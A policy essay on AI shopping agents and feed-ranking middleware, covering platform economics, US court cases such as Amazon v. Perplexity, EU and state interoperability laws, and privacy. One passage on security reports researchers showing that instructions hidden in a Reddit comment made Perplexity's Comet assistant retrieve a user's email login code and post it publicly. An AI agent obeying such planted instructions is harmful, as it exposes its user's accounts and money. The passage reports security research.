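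If an agent orders the wrong size, the shop has to handle the return, even though its terms make the account holder responsible. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) points out that such an error could come from biased data, a weak model or the agent misreading what the user wanted. Deciding who should pay would be hard without a record of what the user asked for and what the shop showed the agent.

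Platforms are least likely to stress advertising as a reason for resisting outside rankers and agents. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that ignores sponsored products threatens that income. Advertisers also have little reason to pay for a click if no person saw the ad. On a free social network, losing advertising revenue could lead to fees or worse service for everyone. A shop has less justification for resisting agents because it also earns money when they buy something.

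Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, so critics suspect that its rules protect Amazon from competitors. Its terms do little to ease that suspicion, because they let Amazon refuse an agent that meets every technical requirement. A promise to admit any agent that passed a published security test would be more convincing.

### When a platform gains by cooperating

Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Shopify welcomed Muse while Amazon banned it. Shopify has opened a catalog of a billion listings to shopping agents. It mainly sells software and payment services to merchants, so it benefits when they sell more and has much less advertising revenue to lose than Amazon.

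A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a share x of the orders that agents bring are new to a platform, and it earns m on each. The remaining orders would have come anyway, and on each of those it loses a in advertising. Letting agents in pays if:

x × m > (1 − x) × a

Suppose a platform earns $4 on each order it would otherwise have missed and loses $2 in advertising on each order it would have received anyway. Allowing agents is then profitable only if more than a third of their orders are new. A platform with no advertising revenue to lose gains from any new order. Amazon has the most advertising revenue to lose, and it already has so many customers that relatively few of the agents' orders would be new. That share rises if agents can buy the same goods from its rivals, so Amazon would lose more sales by refusing agents as they spread. eBay is already talking to potential partners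 about how agents could bring it new customers.

Social platforms have less to gain in sales, but an outside ranker that leaves ads in place could retain people who would otherwise quit. Platforms might also get better information about what users want. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* that users keep a profile of their preferences and let services consult it with permission. A service could then make sensible recommendations to new users and would have less need to guess from clicks, which users may make strategically.

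The terms of any deal also matter to users. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, lists how money will change hands as one of the open questions. Muse launched without ads, but Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If shops pay agents a commission, the agents gain access but lose independence. *Who Are We Recommending To?* suggests that sellers compete for agents' attention with information that software can compare, such as service guarantees. An agent could then favor a shop for promising delivery by Friday, which would at least benefit the user.

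## Whether US law lets a platform shut out a user's agent

A platform that can't block an agent technically can sue the agent's maker. American platforms have often relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Companies can also sue under it, but they must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains.

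The Act is easy to apply to a thief with a stolen password but harder to apply to a shopping agent. The customer has the right to use the account and wants the agent's help, but the company that owns the servers doesn't want the agent there.

### From Power Ventures to Van Buren

The leading case on this conflict involved Power, a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. In 2008 Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, which it used to send invitations promoting itself. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

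In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that users' consent may have been enough to authorize Power's access at first, but not after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The court compared Power to someone who has a friend's permission and key to open a safe-deposit box but carries a shotgun into the bank. The bank can turn that person away even though the friend agreed.

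The same decision held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The platform had to revoke access expressly, which it could do with one letter. A developer who ignored the letter risked a lawsuit under a criminal statute, even if every user had asked for the tool.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because liability depends on whether a person may enter that part of a computer, whatever their reason. It described access as a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

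The Ninth Circuit took a similarly narrow view in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), concluding that collecting data from public pages probably isn't access without authorization. Neither decision overturned *Power Ventures*, which concerned accounts behind a login. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied *Power Ventures* to AI agents before Amazon sued Perplexity.

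### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity about a year before the lawsuit to stop using shopping agents on its site. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to give the assistant a name that Amazon's servers could recognize and block. Technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed to keep Comet out.

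In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She thought the question was close but followed the reasoning of *Power Ventures*, because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's assistant to access customers' accounts, even though the customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused her order before it took effect.

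At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung raised the possibility that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. That version of events would have favored Amazon. On August 4, however, Tung and the other two judges threw out the injunction. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. A customer asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
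2. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, which the assistant carries out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The court took this description largely from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organizations joined. Citing *Van Buren*, the court read "access" as entering a computer system, and concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Because the Act applies to people and companies, and the assistant is a tool, the court concluded that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon.

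The important step was deciding whose tool the assistant was. Calling it a tool doesn't settle much on its own, since people can also use tools to gain access unlawfully. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were hardly passive when they directed the assistant through password-protected pages. This objection is reasonable because when a customer asks for batteries, Perplexity's model chooses what to click.

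The court was also cautious because judges resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the judges as calling that reading "a novel interpretation far afield from the statute's purpose". This second argument is stronger than the one about tools because it doesn't depend on where Perplexity put its servers.

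The judges rejected the California claim for the same reason as the federal one, but that reason is harder to accept under California's law, which defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes it. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the assistant's visits to particular pages.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. The complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers, and relied more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation matters because the August ruling assessed only Amazon's chance of winning on the evidence available then. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers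 contacted Amazon's, the case will look much more like *Power Ventures*.

### Other kinds of agent

The judges limited their ruling to Comet's assistant on Amazon's site. They distinguished *Power Ventures* and discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a lower court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data already delivered to the user's computer. Together, the cases suggest the following legal positions for makers of different tools.

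| Tool | What contacts the platform | Closest case | Maker's likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension that reads a feed the browser has already loaded | User's browser | *BrandTotal* | Not liable |
| Assistant that clicks in the user's browser on its maker's instructions | User's browser | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Not liable |
| Program that collects pages open to the public | Maker's server | *hiQ* | Not liable |
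| Agent that logs in from its maker's servers after the platform has told it to stop | Maker's server | *Power Ventures* | Liable |

The re-ranking extensions tested on X and Facebook fit the first two rows, even though they send posts to a server for scoring. Their outside collectors are riskier if they log in to gather posts.

The last row is the least certain. *Power Ventures* mostly concerned permission, and the judges assumed, without examining the question closely, that Power itself had accessed Facebook. A company that runs agents on its own servers could argue that its customers are the ones using the agents. In McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman mentions a copyright case about Cablevision's remote video recorder. The court treated customers as the ones making the copies because they pressed the button,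 even though the machines belonged to Cablevision.

Goldman also gives a counterexample, Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. RMG lost even though the brokers ran the software. Goldman thinks a software provider that does too much for its users may cross an "invisible line" and become legally responsible for what they do.

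For now, the legally safest design is an agent that works through the user's own computer. It can also keep passwords there, as Comet does, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. But such an agent stops when the user closes the laptop, so it can't watch for a price drop overnight. The law therefore discourages developers from offering one of the most useful things an agent could do, which is to work while the user is away.

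Hiding the agent's identity doesn't seem to change who accesses the site. Comet didn't identify itself, and Perplexity still won the appeal. Concealment could matter more under other laws, especially if an agent bypasses a technical barrier. Wilson Sonsini mentions the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rules against bypassing access controls on copyrighted material, but the Ninth Circuit didn't consider those rules.

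An agent's maker would face different legal problems if it copied pages for another purpose, such as keeping customers' screenshots to build a database of Amazon's prices. The CFAA would probably still not apply, because under *Van Buren* an improper purpose doesn't turn permitted access into hacking. Copyright law could protect the photos and reviews in the screenshots, though not the prices. Order histories would raise privacy issues, and Amazon's terms forbid using "account information for the benefit of any third party". The August ruling doesn't protect a company against copyright, privacy or contract claims like these.

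### Enforcing the terms of service

Platforms can still set rules by contract. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its ruling did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". hiQ, for example, succeeded against LinkedIn on the CFAA but later lost on breach of contract, and the case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

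Amazon relied on its terms when it blocked Meta's Muse in September. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon couldn't use its robots.txt file to block Muse because Muse gave no name to list in it. The notice shown to Muse's users cites conditions they have agreed to.

The wording of that notice reflects the fact that contract terms apply only to people who have accepted them. Amazon's customers have, but the company that makes the agent may not have. In 2024 a court rejected Meta's contract claim against the data company Bright Data because Meta's terms didn't cover collecting public data while logged out. To win a case against an agent's maker over the platform's terms, a platform would have to show that the maker had accepted them or had induced customers to break them. The second claim seems plausible against a company that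 advertises shopping on Amazon as a feature.

A lawsuit against one customer would rarely be worth bringing, because contract damages normally compensate for actual losses, and Amazon loses very little advertising income when an agent buys one pack of batteries. Closing the customer's account would cost Amazon less than suing and would frighten the customer more.

Platforms can also sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim that covers interference with someone else's property, including computers. But in California, the plaintiff must show that the interference damaged the computers or impaired their operation. Agents that opened many extra pages for millions of users might do that, but one person's shopping assistant almost certainly wouldn't.

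Goldman raises the possibility that if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, the customer could in theory become the defendant in a CFAA case. *Power Ventures* offers customers some protection, because breaking a site's terms isn't enough to violate the CFAA, but Amazon's notice also tells customers that their agent isn't authorized. Amazon could argue that anyone who continues after seeing the notice is in the same position as Power after Facebook's letter.

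That argument is weak as long as the account stays open. The customer may still enter every page the agent visits, so the gate is up in *Van Buren*'s terms, and Amazon objects only to the customer's use of an agent. A customer who opened a new account to get around a ban would be in a weaker legal position. The Ninth Circuit's concern about criminal liability suggests that it would hesitate to punish ordinary shoppers, but it hasn't ruled on such a case.

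### Filtering tools and Section 230

Developers of middleware may have another defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section is best known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but it also protects those who provide "the technical means to restrict access" to material that a user or provider considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

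The Ninth Circuit applied that clause to software on a user's own computer in 2009. Kaspersky's security program had blocked software from Zango, an online advertising company, and Zango sued. The court held that the clause protected Kaspersky. In 2019 it ruled in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* that the clause doesn't cover a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. A filter supplied by a rival platform might therefore get less protection than one from a university.

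Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to extend this protection to social media. He planned a browser extension called Unfollow Everything 2.0, modeled on the tool for which Facebook had banned Louis Barclay. Like the original, it would empty a user's feed, but users could also choose to share data for a study of the effects. He sued Meta in May 2024, before releasing the tool, with lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute representing him. He asked the court to rule that Section 230 protected him and that the tool wouldn't violate the CFAA.

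Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the suit in November 2024 as premature, because Zuckerman hadn't built the tool. He remained free to build it and sue again, but the decision didn't settle whether the clause covers such tools. Developers may therefore have to write the software and risk a lawsuit before a court will rule on whether it is legal.

If a court reached the question, the word "objectionable" could weaken Zuckerman's case, because Unfollow Everything removes everyone from the feed, including friends whose posts the user enjoys. Zuckerman could reply that users object to the endless feed those posts form together, and that the clause lets users decide what is objectionable. This reading seems fair, but no court has confirmed it for this kind of tool.

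The clause covers some re-rankers more clearly than others. An extension that hides insults restricts access to them in the ordinary sense. Moving them 100 places down the feed probably counts too, though a platform could argue that users can still scroll to them. The ranking that reduced polarization most in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge added news stories, which doesn't restrict access to anything, so it would have the weakest claim to protection. The clause might protect a shopping agent for hiding sponsored products, but not for placing orders.

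Even a clear victory under Section 230 wouldn't protect developers from a copyright suit or a prosecution under the CFAA, because the section has exceptions for intellectual property and federal criminal law. The section also protects developers only from liability, so it gives them no right to an API and doesn't stop a platform from changing its code to break their tools.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* may help Zuckerman more than Section 230 does, at least against a hacking claim. Unfollow Everything 2.0 would run in the user's browser and press buttons the user could press by hand. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user would be the one accessing Facebook. Meta could still sue over its terms of service, so Section 230's filtering clause remains important as a possible defense to a contract claim.

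### Consumer choice and security

Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that Comet does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had said the assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the court didn't choose between the two descriptions. Amazon's seems more accurate, since autofill doesn't choose a product. But people are also allowed to ask a friend to shop for them, so an agent shouldn't be banned just because it makes choices.

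Amazon also argued that the assistant might not find customers the best product or price. The judges considered this weak evidence of the irreparable harm that an injunction requires. The worry has some basis, as tests have found agents that favor whatever a shop puts in the top row, but this mostly hurts the customer, who can stop using the agent. Amazon has since complained that agents bypass its personalized pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history, though some customers may want that.

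Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). EFF welcomed the ruling because, it says, big companies often use the CFAA to intimidate small developers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU had warned in a brief that a victory for Amazon could endanger tools that journalists and researchers use to study platforms, since those tools also depend on access volunteered by users. The publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon.

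Security is Amazon's better argument, although the judges found its evidence unconvincing. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet retrieve a login code from a user's email and post it publicly. A similar attack on a shopping account could cost both Amazon and the customer money.

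But the CFAA is a poor tool for reducing that risk. Under Amazon's theory, whether an agent is legal depends on Amazon's permission, regardless of how secure the agent is. Contract terms have the same flaw when they let a platform refuse any agent for any reason.

Amazon's loss in the Ninth Circuit didn't require it to admit agents, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks after the ruling. Agent makers are free to try to gain access, but to guarantee it they need a law that requires platforms to let their agents in.

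## Laws that require platforms to open up

Legislators can require a platform to open up in several ways, not all of which help middleware. A right to data portability lets Facebook users download their posts and lists of friends or have Facebook send them to another service. A duty to exchange messages lets users write from another app to a friend on Facebook Messenger. Regulators call this horizontal interoperability because it connects services of the same kind. A duty to admit outside rankers would let users choose another company to order their Facebook feeds. That is a form of vertical interoperability, in which an outside service works on top of a platform. Most laws so far cover only data exports and messages.

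### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose very large services connect businesses with consumers. The European Commission has designated seven, including Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The rules apply only to services the Commission has named, which include the social networks Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, but not X.

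Article 6 gives users the right to export their data. Gatekeepers must provide the data to users free of charge, and must give companies that users authorize continuous, real-time access to it. The European Commission's first review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), reports that more than 40 companies have built on these exports. Ana could let a shopping agent read her Amazon purchase history and a ranker read her Facebook likes, so both would start with some information about her tastes. But the right to export doesn't entitle the agent to search Amazon's store or place an order, or the ranker to read her feed, which consists mostly of other people's posts.

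Article 6 also forbids gatekeepers from favoring their own products in rankings, and requires them to offer fair conditions of access to businesses that use their social networks. A middleware company might argue that it is such a business. However, the provision doesn't mention handing over a feed for someone else to rank, so the company would need a sympathetic regulator.

Article 7 of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires WhatsApp and Messenger to connect, free of charge, with any rival messaging service that asks, while preserving their level of encryption. The duty first covered texts and files sent between two people, and extends to calls four years after designation as a gatekeeper. BirdyChat was one of the first services to connect with WhatsApp, according to the European Commission's *DMA Review*. Euroconsumers' *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) describes take-up as limited.

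The European Parliament wanted Article 7 to cover social networks too, but negotiators dropped them and told the Commission to reconsider later, as CERRE's *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (2026) recounts. In April 2026 the Commission decided it was still too early to include them. It found that connecting social networks was more complex than connecting messaging services, that demand was limited, and that Article 7 had not applied for long enough to judge. EFF accused the Commission of using complexity as an excuse.

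Extending Article 7 would have helped outside rankers only indirectly. If users could move to another network and still receive their friends' Facebook posts, that network could rank the posts for them. But they would have to leave Facebook to get a different ranking, which middleware is supposed to make unnecessary.

The European Commission's evidence suggests that people might prefer to stay on their current social networks. In a survey across all 27 member states, consumers showed more interest in outside services that work on top of a social network than in connections between networks, according to a Commission staff paper. The study behind the decision defined such services broadly, giving moderation and polling tools as examples, so the survey isn't direct evidence of demand for outside ranking tools. WIK's *Study of interoperability tools in the digital single market*, a summary of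 that study, calls both kinds of connection technically feasible but warns that badly designed duties could further entrench the gatekeepers.

The Commission made no changes to the DMA for AI but said it would assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category the law already covers. Designation would put duties on the assistant's supplier. Designating ChatGPT, for example, might require OpenAI to stop it from favoring OpenAI's own products, but would not require Amazon to admit ChatGPT's shopping agents.

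Two proceedings against Google that the Commission opened in January 2026 may help independent agents sooner. One concerns how Android must open its features to other companies' AI services, and the other access to Google's search data. FOTI's *Opening Social Media*, which argues for stronger EU rules, warns that without them the agents plugged into social networks will belong to the dominant companies. Access to Android would let an independent agent do more on Ana's phone, but Facebook could still refuse to deal with it.

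### Choosing among the platform's own rankings

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates ranking directly. Under Article 27, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their ranking algorithms use and how users can influence them. A platform that offers several rankings must let users switch easily at any time. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, to offer at least one ranking that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

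In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier for Dutch users to reach, and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the unprofiled one. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case. Meta said it would appeal.

That makes the choice more useful, but the platform still decides which options to offer. A plain chronological feed satisfies Article 38, even if Ana wants to see less contempt and more local news.

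### Utah's law and the American bills

Utah passed the first American law of this kind in March 2025, and it took effect on July 1, 2026. The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (Utah Legislature, 2025) requires social media companies to let users export their data and to maintain an interface, based on an open protocol, for sharing that data with other services. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation. Deseret News (2025) reported that critics predicted courts would block the law, as they had blocked Utah's earlier rules on social media and minors, while supporters thought it was lawsuit-proof because it focused on contracts instead of content. No court challenge appears to have followed.

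The Act exempts "ranking systems" from the duty to provide access. A company could still use the interface to build its own feed. If Ana lived in Utah, she could authorize the company to receive her posts and her list of friends, but each friend would have to authorize access to their own posts, and the Act covers only people located in the state. The company would also have to show the feed in its own app, because the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which take effect in July 2027, specify that a platform needn't accept any data through the interface. Facebook could therefore ignore a new order that a ranker sent back.

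Other states have copied Utah's approach. By late February 2026, Virginia's Senate had passed a bill 40–0 and both chambers in South Dakota had passed another, according to Stout's *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending* (2026). New York and South Carolina had bills in committee, California had one planned, and a New Hampshire committee had voted 16–0 against its version.

The Virginia and California proposals also cover AI services, which would have to let users move their prompts, chat histories and the conclusions a model has drawn about them. Stout objects that no standard format exists and that a transcript means little outside the model that produced it. The lack of a format is an obstacle, but a new agent can be useful without reproducing the old one's answers. Another language model can read an ordinary transcript and learn that its user is allergic to nuts and hates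 aisle seats. This provision would do more than any other in these bills to keep users from being locked in to an agent because of what it knows about them.

The federal bill goes further. Senators Mark Warner, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025) in May of that year, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It would apply to communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. Besides portability and interoperability, it would let a user appoint a "custodial third-party agent" to manage their interactions, content and settings on the same terms as the user. The agent would have to:

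- register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- avoid acting for its own benefit to the user's detriment;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- make no commercial use of the data, though it could charge the user a fee.

A platform could refuse such an agent only if the agent hadn't registered or had repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity. Today, the platform can refuse for almost any reason. A service like Unfollow Everything would probably qualify, because Ana can unfollow people herself. A ranker is a harder case because the bill gives an agent no more access than the user has. The ranker could work with the posts Facebook delivers to Ana but couldn't request the candidate set.

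| Law or bill | Export of user's data | Exchange between services | Outside ranking of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Yes | Messages only | No |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | No, only a choice among the platform's rankings |
| Utah Digital Choice Act | Yes | Yes, with each user's consent | No |
| ACCESS Act (not passed) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, for posts already delivered |

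### How far a mandate should go

In *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, the Yale legal scholar Madhavi Singh (2025) argues for a much stronger law. It would require platforms to give all middleware companies access to their APIs on uniform terms, and it would bar platforms from offering their own ranking algorithms. Without both rules, Singh expects power in the market for rankers to become concentrated again.

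The case for compulsory APIs is strong because platforms have a poor record of granting access voluntarily. In 2021 Daphne Keller, a platform-law expert at Stanford, noted in *The Future of Platform Power: Making Middleware Work* that Twitter was working on a model for outside curation. Two years later, under a new owner, the company shut out rival apps instead.

A ban on platforms' own rankings would remove a conflict of interest, because a platform that competes with outside rankers has reason to give them slower or poorer data. The ban would also guarantee outside rankers some customers, since every user would need one. But it would take away a feed that many people are content with, and somebody would have to assign a ranker to users who didn't pick one.

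Less drastic rules could achieve part of the same result. The ACCESS Act would require a platform to offer competitors interfaces equivalent to those that connect its own services. If the same principle applied to ranking, Facebook could keep its algorithm but would have to give outside rankers the same candidate posts at the same speed. Utah's Act contained a similar duty, which the 2026 amendments deleted. Legislators could also require a choice screen when someone opens an account. Makers of alternative browsers say that browser choice screens under the DMA have led to a surge in use of their products.

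Singh concedes that the middleware market might consolidate anyway, but cites the antitrust cases against AT&T and Microsoft to argue that even a temporary opening spurs innovation. That may be true, but a temporary opening would do less to address Fukuyama's worry about political power, because a single dominant ranker would have much of the influence that Facebook has now.

Advocates of open protocols would rather build networks that don't need a law to make them open. Bluesky shows that this can work without anyone having to define its interface in a statute or litigate over it. The drawback is that a Bluesky feed can't rank posts by a user's friends who are only on Facebook.

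Stout opposes all mandates and sees little evidence that consumers want them. People already keep accounts on several services, and a Reddit comment makes little sense in a LinkedIn feed. Stout also cites research that found China's interoperability rules added very little convenience for consumers and mainly benefited other large platforms. These objections to moving posts between networks are reasonable, but they are weaker against outside ranking, which would leave Ana's Facebook posts on Facebook.

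### The First Amendment after *Moody v. NetChoice*

Keller considered middleware attractive partly because, unlike many plans to regulate platforms, it didn't violate the First Amendment. Three years later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate and arrange posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of situations the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as an editor does, and that a state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of opinions.

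The majority expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior and don't apply the platform's own standards. Platforms may therefore have weaker protection for an engagement formula than for a rule against hate speech. A court would struggle to separate the two because feeds usually combine them, for example by predicting clicks and also demoting low-quality news.

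A law that let Ana choose an outside ranker would have a fair chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Its purpose would be to promote competition and user choice, regardless of which opinions the rankers favored. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Court upheld a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, because the rule served important interests unrelated to suppressing particular views. Ana would also be unlikely to mistake the ranker's choices for Facebook's, since she had picked the ranker herself. Facebook could object that the law forces it to display, inside its own app, a selection it finds repellent. Letting the ranker show the feed in a separate app would weaken that objection.

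Singh's ban is much harder to defend because it would forbid platforms from doing something the *Moody* majority described as expression. A court could accept the goal of competition and still strike down the ban, reasoning that the platform's ranking could remain as one option among several.

Export rules interfere least with what a platform shows, but they may also be challenged in court. NetChoice, the trade group that brought the *Moody* case, told Virginia's legislators that their bill violated the Constitution.

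### Feasibility, funding and moderation

Keller supports middleware, but in the same essay she named four practical problems that its advocates would have to solve.

One question is whether small companies can process so much data remotely. Keller was cautiously optimistic, and experience since then supports her. Bluesky's feeds run on outside servers, and the extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge got its rankings back in half a second. Cost depends heavily on whether a ranker can reuse its scores. If a ranker has a million users who each open their feed ten times a day, and the platform sends 500 candidate posts each time, it has five billion posts to score a day. At 0.04 cents a post, scoring each separately would cost $2 million a day, or $60 a month per user. But the same public posts turn up in many feeds. If each appears in 1,000 candidate sets on average, the ranker has only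 five million different posts to score a day, and the cost falls to 6 cents a month per user. Applying each user's own weights to the stored scores adds almost no cost.

Somebody still has to pay for the staff and servers, and Keller doubted that middleware would appear at scale without a profit motive. A simple formula shows why Maréchal objected to Fukuyama's idea of sharing the platforms' advertising revenue. If a law set the ranker's share at s and the platform earned R a month from a user, then:

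ranker's monthly income per user = s × R

With R at $10 and a 5% share, the ranker would earn 50 cents a month from Ana. If she spent twice as long on Facebook and saw twice as many ads, it would earn about a dollar. A fixed payment of 50 cents for each active user would remove the incentive to keep her scrolling, but a regulator would have to pick the amount. Too low a payment would attract no rankers, and too high a payment would attract companies that sign people up with gimmicks and then neglect them.

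None of the laws and bills described above requires revenue sharing. The ACCESS Act's ban on commercial use of data would leave agents mostly dependent on user fees. Relying on enthusiasts instead has clear limits, since one of Bluesky's largest news feeds earned its creator at most about $3,000 in a year.

The next problem Keller raised is the cost of moderation. Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to review posts in dozens of languages, and no middleware company could match that. When a risqué Brazilian song goes viral, it would be wasteful for every ranker to pay for its own translation. Keller suggested a shared database of facts like these, which each company could consult before making its own judgment. She also warned that the database could spread the big platforms' opinions along with the facts.

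In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association wanted people to filter the web with lists from groups they trusted, such as a church or Planned Parenthood. The effort failed because no outside curators came forward. The work was hard and thankless, and the association offered no way to earn money from it.

Language models can now do much of this work cheaply. They can translate the song, explain the slang and rate posts by a user's values, as Alexandria does. If the law covers only ranking, Facebook would also continue to remove illegal and violent material before it reached a ranker. Uniform opinions remain a danger, however, because a hundred rankers that all use the same model to judge whether a post is hateful would offer less variety than their number suggests.

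### Ana's feed and Ben's post

The last problem Keller raises, privacy, is the hardest. Suppose Ana's friend Ben writes about his illness in a post only his friends can see. Ana has asked a middleware company to rank her feed. The company can't judge Ben's post without reading it, and Ben has agreed to share it with Ana but not the company.

Fukuyama's answer was that middleware shouldn't see friends' private posts. This protects their privacy but leaves the middleware with little to rank on platforms where most people post privately. Keller cites Facebook data from before 2020 in which the average user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 made their statuses public. The restriction would exclude less on Twitter, where only about 13% of posts were private.

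The personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed what can happen when a platform lets an app collect data on the friends of people who install it. Only about 270,000 people installed the quiz, but it may have collected data on more than 300 people for each of them. Facebook's rules prohibited the developer from passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, but he did anyway. When Facebook found out in 2015, it asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been.

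A ranker would need less than the quiz took, because it only has to see posts that Facebook is about to show Ana. But it would need them every day, and Ben has many friends. If each of his n friends has a probability p of using an outside ranker, the chance that his post reaches at least one such company is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 150 friends and only 2% of people using rankers, that chance is already 95%.

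Utah's amendments will require Ben's permission before his data goes into someone else's transfer. Keller points out that people might then face a constant stream of requests from companies they have never heard of. A single setting that covered all of his friends' rankers would spare Ben the requests, but most people would probably leave it at the default, so whoever chose the default would largely decide for them.

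Other safeguards would let Ana's ranker work without Ben's permission, by controlling what the company receives or what it may do with it.

| Safeguard | What the company receives | Remaining risk to Ben | Cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on Ana's device | Nothing, if the software can't send data out | Faulty or dishonest software | A smaller, less accurate model |
| Vetted providers | The whole post | A leak or misuse before the regulator acts | Fewer companies to choose from |
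| Limited data fields | For example, a topic label and the time | The label itself may be sensitive | No ranking by what the post actually says |

Lawmakers seem to prefer vetting. The ACCESS Act would register agents and restrict what they do with data. Singh suggests licensing and audits, backed by a general privacy law. *Warner, Husted, Britt Lead Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children on Social Media* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes Sammy's Law, a bill that would let FTC-regulated companies send parents safety alerts about their children's accounts. Vetting would improve on the written assurances that Facebook accepted, because a regulator could inspect a company and shut it out. But Ben would still depend on the regulator to catch violations, and the regulator couldn't make a company's staff forget what they had already read.

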